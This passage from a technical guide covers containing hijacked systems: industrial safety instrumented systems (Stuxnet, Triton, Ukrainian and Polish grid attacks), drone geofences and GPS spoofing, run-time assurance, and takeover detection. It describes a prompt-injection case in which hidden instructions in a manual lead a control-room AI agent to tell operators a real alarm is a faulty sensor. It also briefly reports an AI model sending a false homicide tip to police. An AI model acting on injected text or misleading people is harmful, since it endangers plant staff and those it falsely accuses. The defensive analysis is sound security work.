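| Do agents share credentials, or can they read any? | Search the agent's files and settings for keys. Withdraw one agent's access and see which others stop working. | All fifty copies use the same bank login, so the office can't cut off one without stopping the rest. |
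| Can a permitted destination pass data on? | Try to send a test word to an outside account through every permitted service, including links and images in the agent's replies. | The test word arrives at a private email address through the company's mail server. |
| Can one agent leave something for another? | Put a test word in a file, a folder name and a shared service. Look for it from a second agent, and again after restarting the first. | The second agent finds the word in a shared temporary folder. |
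| Who can change the settings? | Try to edit the destination list, the container's settings and the broker's rules from the agent's account. Then list every other account that can change them. | The agent can't edit the list, but it can email a helpdesk that adds destinations on request. |

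## Keep the safety system separate: lessons from industrial incidents

A container can keep a hijacked agent away from other computers, but a plant controller has to be connected to the valves it operates, so whoever takes it over can move them at once. Plant engineers have long prepared for controller failures by installing separate equipment that stops the process when it becomes unsafe. A few attacks on industrial sites since 2000 give some idea of how well this equipment and other physical safeguards work when someone causes the failure deliberately.

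### The layers of a plant

Suppose a tank at the chemical works normally holds gas at a pressure of 6 bar, about six times that of the atmosphere. Several layers of equipment control it:

| Layer | What it does at the tank | What a hijacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | A gauge measures the pressure, and valves let gas in and out | Report a false pressure or move a valve |
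| Programmable controller | Reads the gauge and adjusts the valves | Move every valve it operates and send false readings to the screens |
| Operator screens | Display the controller's readings and pass on the operators' orders | Give any order that an operator could give |
| Engineering workstation | Loads new programs into the controller | Replace the controller's program |
| Safety instrumented system | Closes a separate inlet valve if its own gauge reaches 8 bar | Remove the last automatic stop, or stop the process for no reason |

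A *safety instrumented system* is a separate controller whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when it exceeds set limits. It does nothing visible during normal operation, so staff may not notice that it has stopped working until they need it.

An attacker who has hijacked the ordinary controller is already an insider to the process, because the valves carry out any command the controller sends. If the attacker opens the inlet and closes the outlet, the safety system should still close its own valve when the pressure reaches 8 bar. That protection is lost if the attacker can also reach the safety system.

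### Screens that repeat the controller's readings

Stuxnet was malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fragile machines that spin gas at very high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from Stuxnet's code.

The earlier Stuxnet attack took over the plant's protection system, which closed off centrifuges that vibrated too much and opened exhaust valves when the pressure rose. Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the software alarms. Meanwhile, it closed the valves through which gas left the centrifuges. Langner thinks it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the smaller controllers in charge of the exhaust valves read high pressure as normal and kept the exhaust valves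 shut.

The later attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. Langner found that Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program during this attack and did not replay recorded readings, although popular accounts often say it did. The last normal speed stayed in the controller's memory, so any screen that read from there would have shown that speed.

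Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protectors. The attackers could not fake the sound because it did not pass through the controller. At the chemical works, a gauge with its own dial on the side of the tank would offer a similar check, but a second screen that took its readings from the same controller would not.

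It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner had no information on how many controllers it infected, and the centrifuge problems that inspectors reported in 2009 could have had other causes. The evidence for how the attacks worked is much stronger because it comes from the code.

### Operating the equipment by hand

When staff can't trust the screens, they can go to the equipment and operate it themselves. This worked poorly in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. The council's sewerage system had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that received commands by radio. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes how a man who had supervised the system's installation for a contractor attacked it after the council refused to hire him. He drove around the district at least 46 times with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's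 station computers, and sent false commands to the pumps. Abrams and Weiss call him an insider, although he had never worked for the council.

The stations identified themselves by number, and the attacker could use any number. An investigator traced false messages to "station 14" and renumbered the real station 14 as 3, so that any further message from 14 would be fake. This helped only briefly. The attacker temporarily shut the investigator's computer out of the network and began identifying himself as station 1.

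The council sent workers to run the pumps by hand, but this was not enough, and a station overflowed on 26 March, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022). About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. The water service later spent more than A$75,000 on new locks for its pumping stations, according to Crawford's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, but locks do not stop commands sent by radio.

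Ukrainian electricity companies had more success with manual operation. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the operators' computers at three regional companies and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. About 225,000 customers lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reports that the attackers then locked the operators out of their computers. They also overwrote the firmware (built-in software) of devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had recovered their computers. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours.

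The Ukrainian crews had an easier job in one respect, because a breaker stays closed once someone closes it, whereas a sewage pump has to start and stop as sewage arrives. The attackers had presumably also lost their own means of opening the breakers again when they wrecked the communication devices. But the attacker in Maroochy could keep sending commands for another four weeks after the spill.

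In December 2016, another attack cut power at a Ukrainian substation. The utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018).

Manual operation can be an independent control if staff can first disconnect the equipment from remote commands. The owner also needs to check whether it is fast enough. Suppose two people on duty at the chemical works have to close 12 valves by hand, and each valve takes one person five minutes, including the walk. They would need half an hour. If the tank could burst in ten minutes, an automatic system has to protect it until they finish.

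Staff may also have to keep working this way for a long time. Two months after the 2015 attack, the Ukrainian companies were still running under constraints, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's response team for industrial systems.

### A key in the wrong position

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, which Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) identifies as Petro Rabigh. They came in through a badly configured firewall, stole administrators' passwords and reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They installed the Triton malware there, disguised as a tool for reading the controllers' logs.

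The Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that should have stopped the attackers. According to Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems*, the controllers accept a new program only when the key is turned to "PROGRAM". Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the key was in that position during the attack. The refinery had also connected the safety controllers to its operations network, contrary to standard practice.

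On 2 June, an early version of Triton accidentally made one safety controller shut down, which stopped the refinery for a week. The manufacturer's engineers blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted with the attackers still in its network. Nine weeks later, six controllers shut down and brought the refinery to a safe stop after a check comparing the program code in their duplicate processors failed. Investigators found the malware after this second shutdown.

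The shutdown worked because the controllers were designed to stop the process whenever they detected a fault in their code, whether or not an attack had caused it. The refinery was also lucky that the attackers had made a mistake. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that Triton can do what its makers intended. A more careful attacker might load a program that passes the controllers' check and then doesn't respond to dangerous pressure.

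Operators had also seen alarms indicating that the controllers were in program mode, but dismissed them because the refinery's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. Jeffries and colleagues recommend such an alarm, but it does little good unless someone is required to find out who turned the key.

The chemical works could leave the switch in the "RUN" position, remove the key and have a shift supervisor sign it out for each planned change. This routine has to be in place before an attack, because turning the key back afterwards will block the next program but won't remove code already in the controller's memory.

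### What kept running in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The farms lost contact with the distribution companies that supervise them but kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national response team.

The attackers got in through firewalls that let anyone on the internet log in with just a password. At most of the farms, they then used a default account to log in to the controllers that communicated with the distribution company, and loaded corrupted firmware. Each controller crashed, restarted and crashed again. The controllers handled remote supervision, not generation, so the turbines and solar panels could keep running without them.

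That separation helped, but it only partly explains the outcome. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the faulty equipment. A wind farm may keep running after it loses a relay, but the next fault could do more damage, so an owner should check the protective equipment before assuming that a running farm is safe.

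Some of the controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, which indicates whether it came from the manufacturer, but none of them had this feature turned on. Even if they had, a flaw in the controllers' software would have let an attacker bypass the check. A physical switch that blocks firmware changes would be harder to defeat remotely.

The same attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Ordinary security software detected and blocked the destructive program.

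A smaller heating plant fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the attackers' route from one of the wind farms into a private mobile network, which a distribution company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. Any device on the network could connect to any other. The attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password and used it to enter the plant's own network. They stopped the main controllers and locked them with a new password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

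Starting at about 7:30 in the morning, the operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. Customers kept their heat and electricity. The attackers remained in the network until after ten, so they could perhaps have stopped the controllers again.

CERT Polska now advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't verify how it is set up. In response to the December attacks, US agencies urged owners to change default passwords immediately and to make suppliers do the same, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

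### Relief valves and other mechanical limits

None of these attacks tested a purely mechanical limit, so the case for such limits is based on engineering reasoning rather than incidents. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves, and dikes to contain spills. They also suggest building safety circuits from relays, electrical switches wired in a fixed arrangement, which are less exposed to cyberattack than programmable controllers.

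A spring-loaded relief valve on a tank opens when the gas pushes harder than the spring, and it has no program for an attacker to replace. The exhaust valves at Natanz did a similar job, but they opened only on a controller's command, so Stuxnet could keep them shut.

A mechanical limit can still be too small for a deliberate attack. Suppose three pipes feed the tank, each delivering up to 4 kilograms of gas per second, and the relief valve can release 6 kilograms per second. The designer may have planned for one inlet valve sticking open, and the relief valve can handle that. But if a hijacker opens all three inlets and closes the outlet, 12 kilograms enter every second, and the pressure keeps rising even though the relief valve is working as designed.

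Idaho National Laboratory warns in a later report that traditional hazard analysis often misses cyber threats, because engineers developed it for physical and operational risks. The chemical works should therefore redo its calculations, assuming that every valve the controller operates is in the worst possible position.

### What case reports leave out

An owner can learn from a few incidents how a safeguard can fail, but not how often it works. These cases became public because something went visibly wrong. If a key in the "RUN" position blocks an attacker's program, the only trace may be a line in a log, and nobody has a count of these events. The published cases therefore probably make safeguards look weaker than they are.

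Other attacks may be missing from the record because staff took them for ordinary faults. In Maroochy, the council and its contractor first suspected a bad installation and reinstalled the software. At the smaller Polish heating plant, maintenance was under way on the morning of the attack, so staff assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The staff reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it first made the case public in August, more than seven months later (CERT Polska, 2026).

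Public information is patchy even for well-known incidents. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) found no comprehensive public record of incidents in that industry. Jeffries and colleagues say little is known about how the Saudi refinery responded to Triton, presumably because of confidentiality agreements. They also say nobody has confidently identified the company, although Idaho National Laboratory names it.

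The evidence from Ukraine is better. The US team that went there relied on interviews and could not independently examine the technical evidence, but SANS and E-ISAC also had malware samples and rated the attack as confirmed. They lacked recordings of the network traffic during the attack. In Poland, the attackers erased many logs, and the heating plant's staff accidentally deleted more when they reset the controllers.

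### Should the safety system share a network with the controllers?

Connecting the two systems has advantages, despite what happened with Triton. Operators can see all the readings together, and engineers can maintain everything from one workstation. Lamar University's *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency* offers some support for the general argument. It credits links between plant and office networks with making chemical plants more efficient, but notes that they create new openings for attackers.

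Better coordination might also prevent needless shutdowns, which can be expensive at a plant that takes a long time to restart. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes how a safety system may stop a plant when the ordinary controls could have brought it back to normal in time.

An owner can avoid many needless stops without letting the safety system depend on the controller. Suppose the tank would take at least 60 seconds to burst after passing 8 bar, even with every inlet open, and the ordinary controller can usually correct the pressure within 20 seconds. The safety system could wait 30 seconds before closing its valve, and someone who hijacked the ordinary controller couldn't use it to lengthen that delay. The safety system shouldn't wait for the controller to report its own failure, because a hijacker could withhold the report until the tank burst.

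Operators mostly need information from the safety system, so the connection can be one-way. ICS-CERT recommends data diodes, whose hardware lets data through in only one direction, and warns against relying on software settings to make a connection read-only. The chemical works could send the safety system's readings to the operators' screens through a diode. Engineers would load new programs from a laptop at the controller's cabinet, after turning the key.

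This arrangement takes the engineers some extra time, but a safety controller should rarely need a new program. The laptop used to load the program then needs protection. Stuxnet reached Natanz on contractors' portable computers and USB sticks, so a plant should keep one laptop for loading programs onto the safety controller and never connect it to anything else.

The case for a two-way link is stronger at an unstaffed site, where each visit may take hours. I expect the owner would still need a mechanical limit that can handle the worst conditions the controllers could cause, since an attacker might reach the control and safety systems at once.

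### Adding AI to the control room

An AI agent that adjusts a plant's controls gives a hijacker another way to reach the process. After the Ukrainian attack, ICS-CERT told owners to prepare for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This advice predates such agents but suits them well.

Suppose the chemical works lets an agent choose the tank's target pressure to save energy, and the ordinary controller accepts only targets between 5 and 7 bar. Someone who hijacks the agent can waste energy but can't bring the tank to 8 bar. If the agent can load programs from the engineering workstation, the hijacker can remove the 7-bar limit. If the agent can also reach the safety system, only the relief valve still protects the tank from overpressure. The agent should therefore have no account on the engineering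 workstation and no connection to the safety system.

An agent that only gives advice can also do harm. It might read hidden instructions in a supplier's manual and then tell the operators that a high-pressure alarm comes from a faulty sensor. Staff at the Saudi refinery and the Polish heating plant accepted innocent explanations even without an AI suggesting them. Operators should read the dial on the tank before they silence an alarm or restart the plant on an agent's advice.

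Many agents will run on another company's computers, which adds a connection that the plant doesn't fully control. CERT Polska's advice for private mobile networks, to permit only the traffic the job requires and watch for anything else, is sensible for this connection too. If the agent's job is only to look for leaks and worn pumps, the plant can send it readings through a one-way data diode, so that a hijacker could move a valve only by persuading a person to do it.

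## Limit where a vehicle can go: geofences

A hijacked drone can fly anywhere within its range, whereas a hijacked plant controller can move only the valves connected to it. A *geofence* is a boundary in space, and equipment on the vehicle or on the ground keeps the vehicle from crossing it. A geofence can keep a vehicle inside an area or out of one. The chemical works might use both kinds, to keep the inspection drone on the site and away from the roof of the control room.

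### How a geofence works

A geofence has four parts. The first is a stored boundary, usually a list of corner points and a maximum height. The second is a position source, usually a satellite navigation receiver. The third is a rule that compares the two to predict whether the vehicle is about to cross the boundary. The fourth is an actuator that prevents the crossing, for example by braking the drone or cutting power to its motors.

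A geofence needs a way to tell whether the drone is inside its boundary. One method, ray casting, draws an imaginary line from the drone to a distant point and counts how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes software that also measures the distance to each side of the fence and estimates how soon the drone will reach it. The software reported to a remote pilot. A fence that only informs a pilot can't control the drone itself, so it can't stop a drone that someone else is flying.

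Some geofences change during flight. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes fences that software draws in real time, such as a sphere around another drone. These are useful in crowded airspace, but the drone has to accept boundary data while flying, which gives an attacker another input to try to exploit.

On most commercial drones, the geofence is part of the autopilot. Stevens and Atkins (2016) objected to this design because the same hardware and software handle every aspect of flight, so one failure can disable the fence along with everything else. An attacker who can load new software into the autopilot can also delete the fence.

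Such a fence may still stop an attacker who has seized only the radio link. If the autopilot rejects any order to cross the boundary, it will reject such orders from the attacker too. This works only if nobody can move the boundary or switch off the fence over that link. The works should therefore load the boundary through the maintenance port before take-off and set the drone to ignore any later changes.

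### How far ahead the fence has to act

The inspection drone flies at 20 metres per second. Suppose it takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, while the receiver updates, the rule runs and the motors respond. The drone covers 20 × 1.5 = 30 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The geofence therefore has to trigger braking 80 metres before the boundary, or 85 metres if the reported position can be wrong by 5 metres.

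A delay of that size is realistic. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) measured 1.033 seconds in a system that enforced its fence from the ground. With that delay, the inspection drone would need about 71 metres plus the position error.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 metres per second, the drone travels 45 metres during the delay and another 112.5 while braking. If the fence acted only 80 metres before the boundary, a drone arriving at that speed would still be doing about 25 metres per second when it crossed. A hijacker may well fly faster than the owner ever does, so the owner should either calculate the margin from the drone's top speed over the ground, including a tailwind, or use a fence that recalculates the margin as the speed changes.

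A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its geofence has to make it turn away. One aircraft might fly straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second and be able to accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared. It would travel 30 metres during the delay and then turn with a radius of 20² ÷ 4 = 100 metres, so it would need 130 metres in all.

On a site 400 metres wide, an 85-metre margin on each side leaves a strip 230 metres wide in which the drone can fly at full speed. It can inspect a tank nearer the edge by slowing down.

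### A forged position moves the fence

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. *Jamming* drowns out the signals so that the receiver can't work out its position, while *spoofing* replaces them with fake ones that make it report a false position.

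Suppose the eastern boundary is 1,000 metres from the take-off point, and an attacker makes the drone's receiver report a position 200 metres west of the true one. The fence acts when the reported distance reaches 920 metres, and the drone stops at a reported 1,000 metres, when it is really at 1,200. It is now 200 metres past the boundary, even though every part of the fence worked as designed.

An attacker who can falsify the drone's reported position can move the drone without sending it any orders. If the drone is hovering and its reported position starts to drift west, the autopilot flies east to correct the error. The reported position barely changes, so it doesn't trigger the fence. A wider margin is a poor solution, because adding 200 metres on each side would close the whole 400-metre site to the drone, and the attacker could choose a larger shift.

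### The 2012 drone test

A team from the University of Texas at Austin showed in 2012 that GPS spoofing works on a real aircraft. The university's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration. Iran had claimed that it captured a US surveillance drone by spoofing in December 2011, but Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, considered that claim highly questionable.

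The team tested its transmitter at White Sands Missile Range on an unmodified drone, about five feet long and typical of those police use. The drone hovered 60 feet up, about 620 metres from the transmitter. The counterfeit signals matched the real ones to within a few metres at the drone's antenna, then overpowered them and captured the receiver. When the team shifted the reported position, the autopilot flew the other way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, the receiver showed the drone climbing, so the autopilot made it descend sharply. A safety pilot was ready to take over.

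This drone measured its height with an altimeter, but its software also used the vertical speed from the satellite receiver to estimate height, and the attack exploited that input. A second sensor gives little protection if the software mixes its readings with the forged ones.

Shepard and colleagues had only short-term control of the drone and found precise steering difficult. To steer it, the attacker had to know its true position to within metres at every moment. Crashing a drone was much easier. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a similar transmitter from scratch with a year's work, and that a cheap commercial signal simulator could at least disrupt a drone's navigation. At a chemical works, a crash in the wrong place could be as bad as precise steering.

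### Interference in war and in civil aviation

On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at targets in Russia hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of the tactic. But Ukraine's government has good reason to blame Russia, and the statement doesn't establish that anyone chose the depot as the target.

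Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, has been more cautious. *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the 39 entries took place on 12 days and that six drones fell in Estonia. Herem listed mistakes in setting the route, technical faults and Russian air defences, including electronic interference, as possible causes. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night on 11 November. Herem had no confirmed explanation for the one that reached Estonia.

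Ukraine sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia over those months, so the 39 were at most about one in fifty of them. This fraction doesn't measure how often spoofing succeeded, because interference may have made many other drones miss their targets without crossing a border.

The evidence from airliners is more systematic. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, says reports of spoofing rose 193% and reports of jamming rose 67% between 2023 and 2025. Some of that increase may come from crews reporting more often. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids this problem by using data that aircraft record automatically. It found 28.1 losses of the satellite signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025.

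A lost signal usually points to jamming, so these figures show how common interference has become but not how often anyone forges a position. Jamming is also the suspected cause of a disturbance that affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands on 9 November 2026 (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). The effects can outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover, longer than many small drones can fly.

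### How a drone can check its position

Satellites can sign their signals cryptographically so that receivers can recognise counterfeits. The signature can be in the navigation message or in the underlying code that receivers use for timing. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues criticised the proposals for civilian GPS because they were years from use and would authenticate each signal only once every five minutes. The inspection drone can fly 6 kilometres in that time. Europe's Galileo system has since started signing its messages for civilian users.

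A signature shows who wrote a message, but a receiver calculates its position from when the message arrives. An attacker can record genuine signed signals and rebroadcast them slightly late, so the receiver also needs to check timing. Signatures don't help against jamming either.

Receivers can also look for physical signs of forgery. Unusually strong signals are suspicious, but Shepard and colleagues warn that a power meter will typically miss counterfeits only slightly stronger than the real signals. A receiver with several antennas can check whether the signals all come from the same direction, as they would from a single counterfeit transmitter, but the extra antennas add cost and weight.

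Another approach is to compare the satellite position with one from *inertial sensors*, which measure the drone's acceleration and rotation. These need no outside signal, so a radio attacker can't forge them, but their errors build up quickly. Suppose the acceleration reading is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity. The position error is half of that multiplied by the time squared:

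| Time since the last trusted position | Inertial position error |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 metres |
| 1 minute | 18 metres |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | 200 metres |
| 20 minutes | 7.2 kilometres |

Comparing the satellite position with the inertial sensors would reveal a sudden jump of 200 metres. But if an attacker shifts the reported position by 200 metres over 200 seconds, the inertial estimate could drift just as far in that time, so the comparison wouldn't show which is right. Drones also normally use satellite positions to correct inertial drift, so the false position would corrupt the inertial estimate too. Better sensors drift more slowly but weigh and cost more.

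A camera can correct the drift by recognising landmarks. This suits a chemical works, where tanks and painted markers stay in place and the drone is never far from one. Correcting drift this way is much harder for a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres at night, or over forest and water. Airline crews can also check their position against radio beacons on the ground, as IATA recommends, but a drone flying low often has no line of sight to the beacons.

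The works could put its own radio beacons around the site, so that an attacker would have to forge two sets of signals that agreed with each other. Whichever check the works chooses, it has to decide what the drone does when the positions disagree. Landing is usually safer than carrying on, but it lets anyone with a jammer ground the drone.

### Simplex: a small controller that overrides a large one

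A geofence can protect against a hijacked autopilot if it runs on separate equipment and can overrule the autopilot. The general method is called *run-time assurance*: a small, thoroughly checked controller monitors a complex one that nobody can fully verify, and takes over when the complex one is about to do something unsafe.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the reasoning with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list always ends up correctly sorted, even if the fast program is full of errors.

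Movement is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's *Simplex architecture* instead rejects any command that could put the vehicle beyond the simple controller's ability to recover, and accepts all others, even poor ones. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the combination as keeping the safety of the simple part while gaining the features of the complex one. For the inspection drone, the test is the margin calculation, which allows any autopilot command that still leaves the drone able to stop before the boundary.

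Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Complex software normally flies the plane but should keep it within limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

Sha's paper is about faults, but much of its reasoning also applies to attacks, because the check doesn't depend on why the complex part gave a dangerous command. In another of Sha's examples, a painkiller pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses the button. But Sha also requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, and a hijacker will try to corrupt it on purpose. A shared processor or settings file is therefore a bigger risk than with accidental faults alone. The guarantee also covers only the failures the designer had in mind, so a spoofed signal breaks it if the designer assumed that the position was correct.

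The actuator has to be separate from the autopilot as well. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA monitor that assesses risks in flight, such as loss of navigation or of the control link, and responds by choosing among the autopilot's flight modes. That is sensible for a lost link, but a hijacked autopilot could ignore the instruction.

### NASA's Safeguard

NASA built a geofencing unit called Safeguard, which Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD* as a separate device carried on the drone. The operator loads the boundaries before the flight, and once the drone is in the air, the unit can act without any input from the radio link or the autopilot.

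Safeguard uses three boundaries. The hard boundary is the line the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies inside it, set back from it by the greatest distance the drone could still travel after an emergency stop. A warning boundary lies further inside. The two inner boundaries move as the drone's speed changes, so a fast drone triggers them earlier.

At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the drone round. At the terminate boundary, it sends a signal on a separate line to a device that forces a landing, opens a parachute or cuts the power to the motors. A drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres while flying at 20 metres per second would travel almost 50 metres forward before hitting the ground, ignoring air resistance. The terminate boundary has to allow for that distance.

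In one series of flights, the drone repeatedly crossed a boundary with Safeguard on board but not connected to anything. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, a drone flew along a street at 8 metres per second towards a forbidden zone over a junction. It approached three times and turned back at the warning boundary each time. The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone flew on despite the warning. Safeguard's terminate signal made it land before it reached the zone.

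This last test is the closest to a hijack, but the autopilot had only stopped responding to commands. Young and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who was trying to defeat the unit. In many of the flight tests, they set the terminate signal to trigger a landing, to avoid wrecking the drones. NASA (2020) later terminated the flights of two drones to measure how they fell. An owner who uses landing as the emergency action should check that something other than the autopilot carries it out, because a hijacked autopilot might not.

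Safeguard's position data are less certain to withstand an attack. Satellite positions can be inaccurate or unavailable near buildings, so the team added a second source, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. They tested this in flights close to buildings but reported no test with forged signals. The second source could expose a forgery if the unit stops the drone whenever the two positions disagree. If the unit averages them or relies on the satellite position, an attacker who forges the satellite signals can still change where the drone is stopped.

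Assuming that the attacker can't reach the separate unit or its stopping device, the fences compare as follows:

| What the attacker controls | Fence inside the autopilot | Separate unit using satellites alone | Separate unit that stops the drone when two position sources disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Works if the link can't change the fence | Works | Works |
| Autopilot software | Fails | Works | Works |
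| Satellite signals | Moves with the false position | Moves with the false position | Works unless the attacker forges both sources |
| Boundary file before take-off | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row is a reason to have a second person compare the loaded boundary with a map before the flight.

Equipment on the ground can also enforce a geofence. In the 2026 system with the delay of about a second, a small tracker on the drone sent its position to a base station, which jammed the drone's control link at the boundary. The system detects a crossing without relying on the autopilot, and it cut off a small quadcopter with 95% accuracy within 50 metres. But jamming the link won't stop a drone that is following a stored route, and the tracker relies on satellite positioning. The inspection drone also needs more than 50 metres to stop, and the works would need legal permission to jam.

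### Why DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones

DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, has moved away from enforced fences. Its old system stopped drones from taking off inside a no-fly zone and made them slow down and hover at its edge, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. In January 2025, DJI replaced its US no-fly zones with warning zones based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator (DJI, 2025). Pilots now see an alert, which they can ignore. DJI had begun similar changes in Europe a year earlier.

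DJI argues that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not required geofencing in more than a decade. They preferred measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, pointed out that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025). DJI's old zones didn't always match the FAA's, and they caused delays. Even during a rescue, a pilot with instant official approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to unlock the drone.

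Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, replied that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) adds that the old system also applied to drones under 250 grams. The case for relying on Remote ID is weaker for these drones, because US rules don't require it when people fly them for fun.

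DJI said it had seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but gave no figures. A drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles that January, a few days before the US change, so the collision is better evidence that the old geofence had gaps than that removing it did harm.

Schulman is probably right about careless pilots, because a geofence keeps them from wandering into a restricted zone. But DJI describes its system as a tool for education rather than enforcement, and Welsh conceded that geofencing was never foolproof, according to TechSpot. A built-in fence that relies on satellite positions can't be counted on to stop a hijacker who alters the drone's software or forges the satellite signals. It could have stopped one who had seized only the radio link, but a warning can't, because it goes either to a pilot who has lost control or to the attacker.

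DJI's reasons apply much less to the chemical works. The works flies one drone over its own land, so it can draw an accurate boundary and rarely needs an exception. If the fire brigade needs the drone outside the fence, a supervisor can load a new boundary while the drone is on the ground. The works shouldn't allow remote unlocking, since a hijacker could then unlock the fence too.

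## Detect a takeover with tripwires and outside measurements

Limits on money, tools and movement restrict how much harm a hijacker can do in a day, but the total harm also depends on how long the hijack lasts. Under the office agent's bank limit, each day the hijack continues can cost another $5,000.

A hijacked system is hard to notice because it uses valid credentials, works from its usual machine and mostly does what it always does. When the office agent steals money, the theft looks like an ordinary payment in the payment system's records. Even odd behaviour can go unnoticed. For example, Anthropic took two months to find and report the false homicide tip that Claude had sent to a police department.

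An owner can use three kinds of detector. A *behavioural alarm* flags activity that is statistically unusual for that system. A *tripwire* is a planted or monitored object, such as a fake password, that raises an alarm when accessed because no legitimate task accesses it. An *outside measurement* comes from an instrument that the system can't write to, such as a ground radar tracking the drone.

### Why most behavioural alarms are false

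Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, such as opening a file or sending an email, and 10 of those actions are hostile. A behavioural alarm catches 90% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 hostile actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the actions it flags are hostile.

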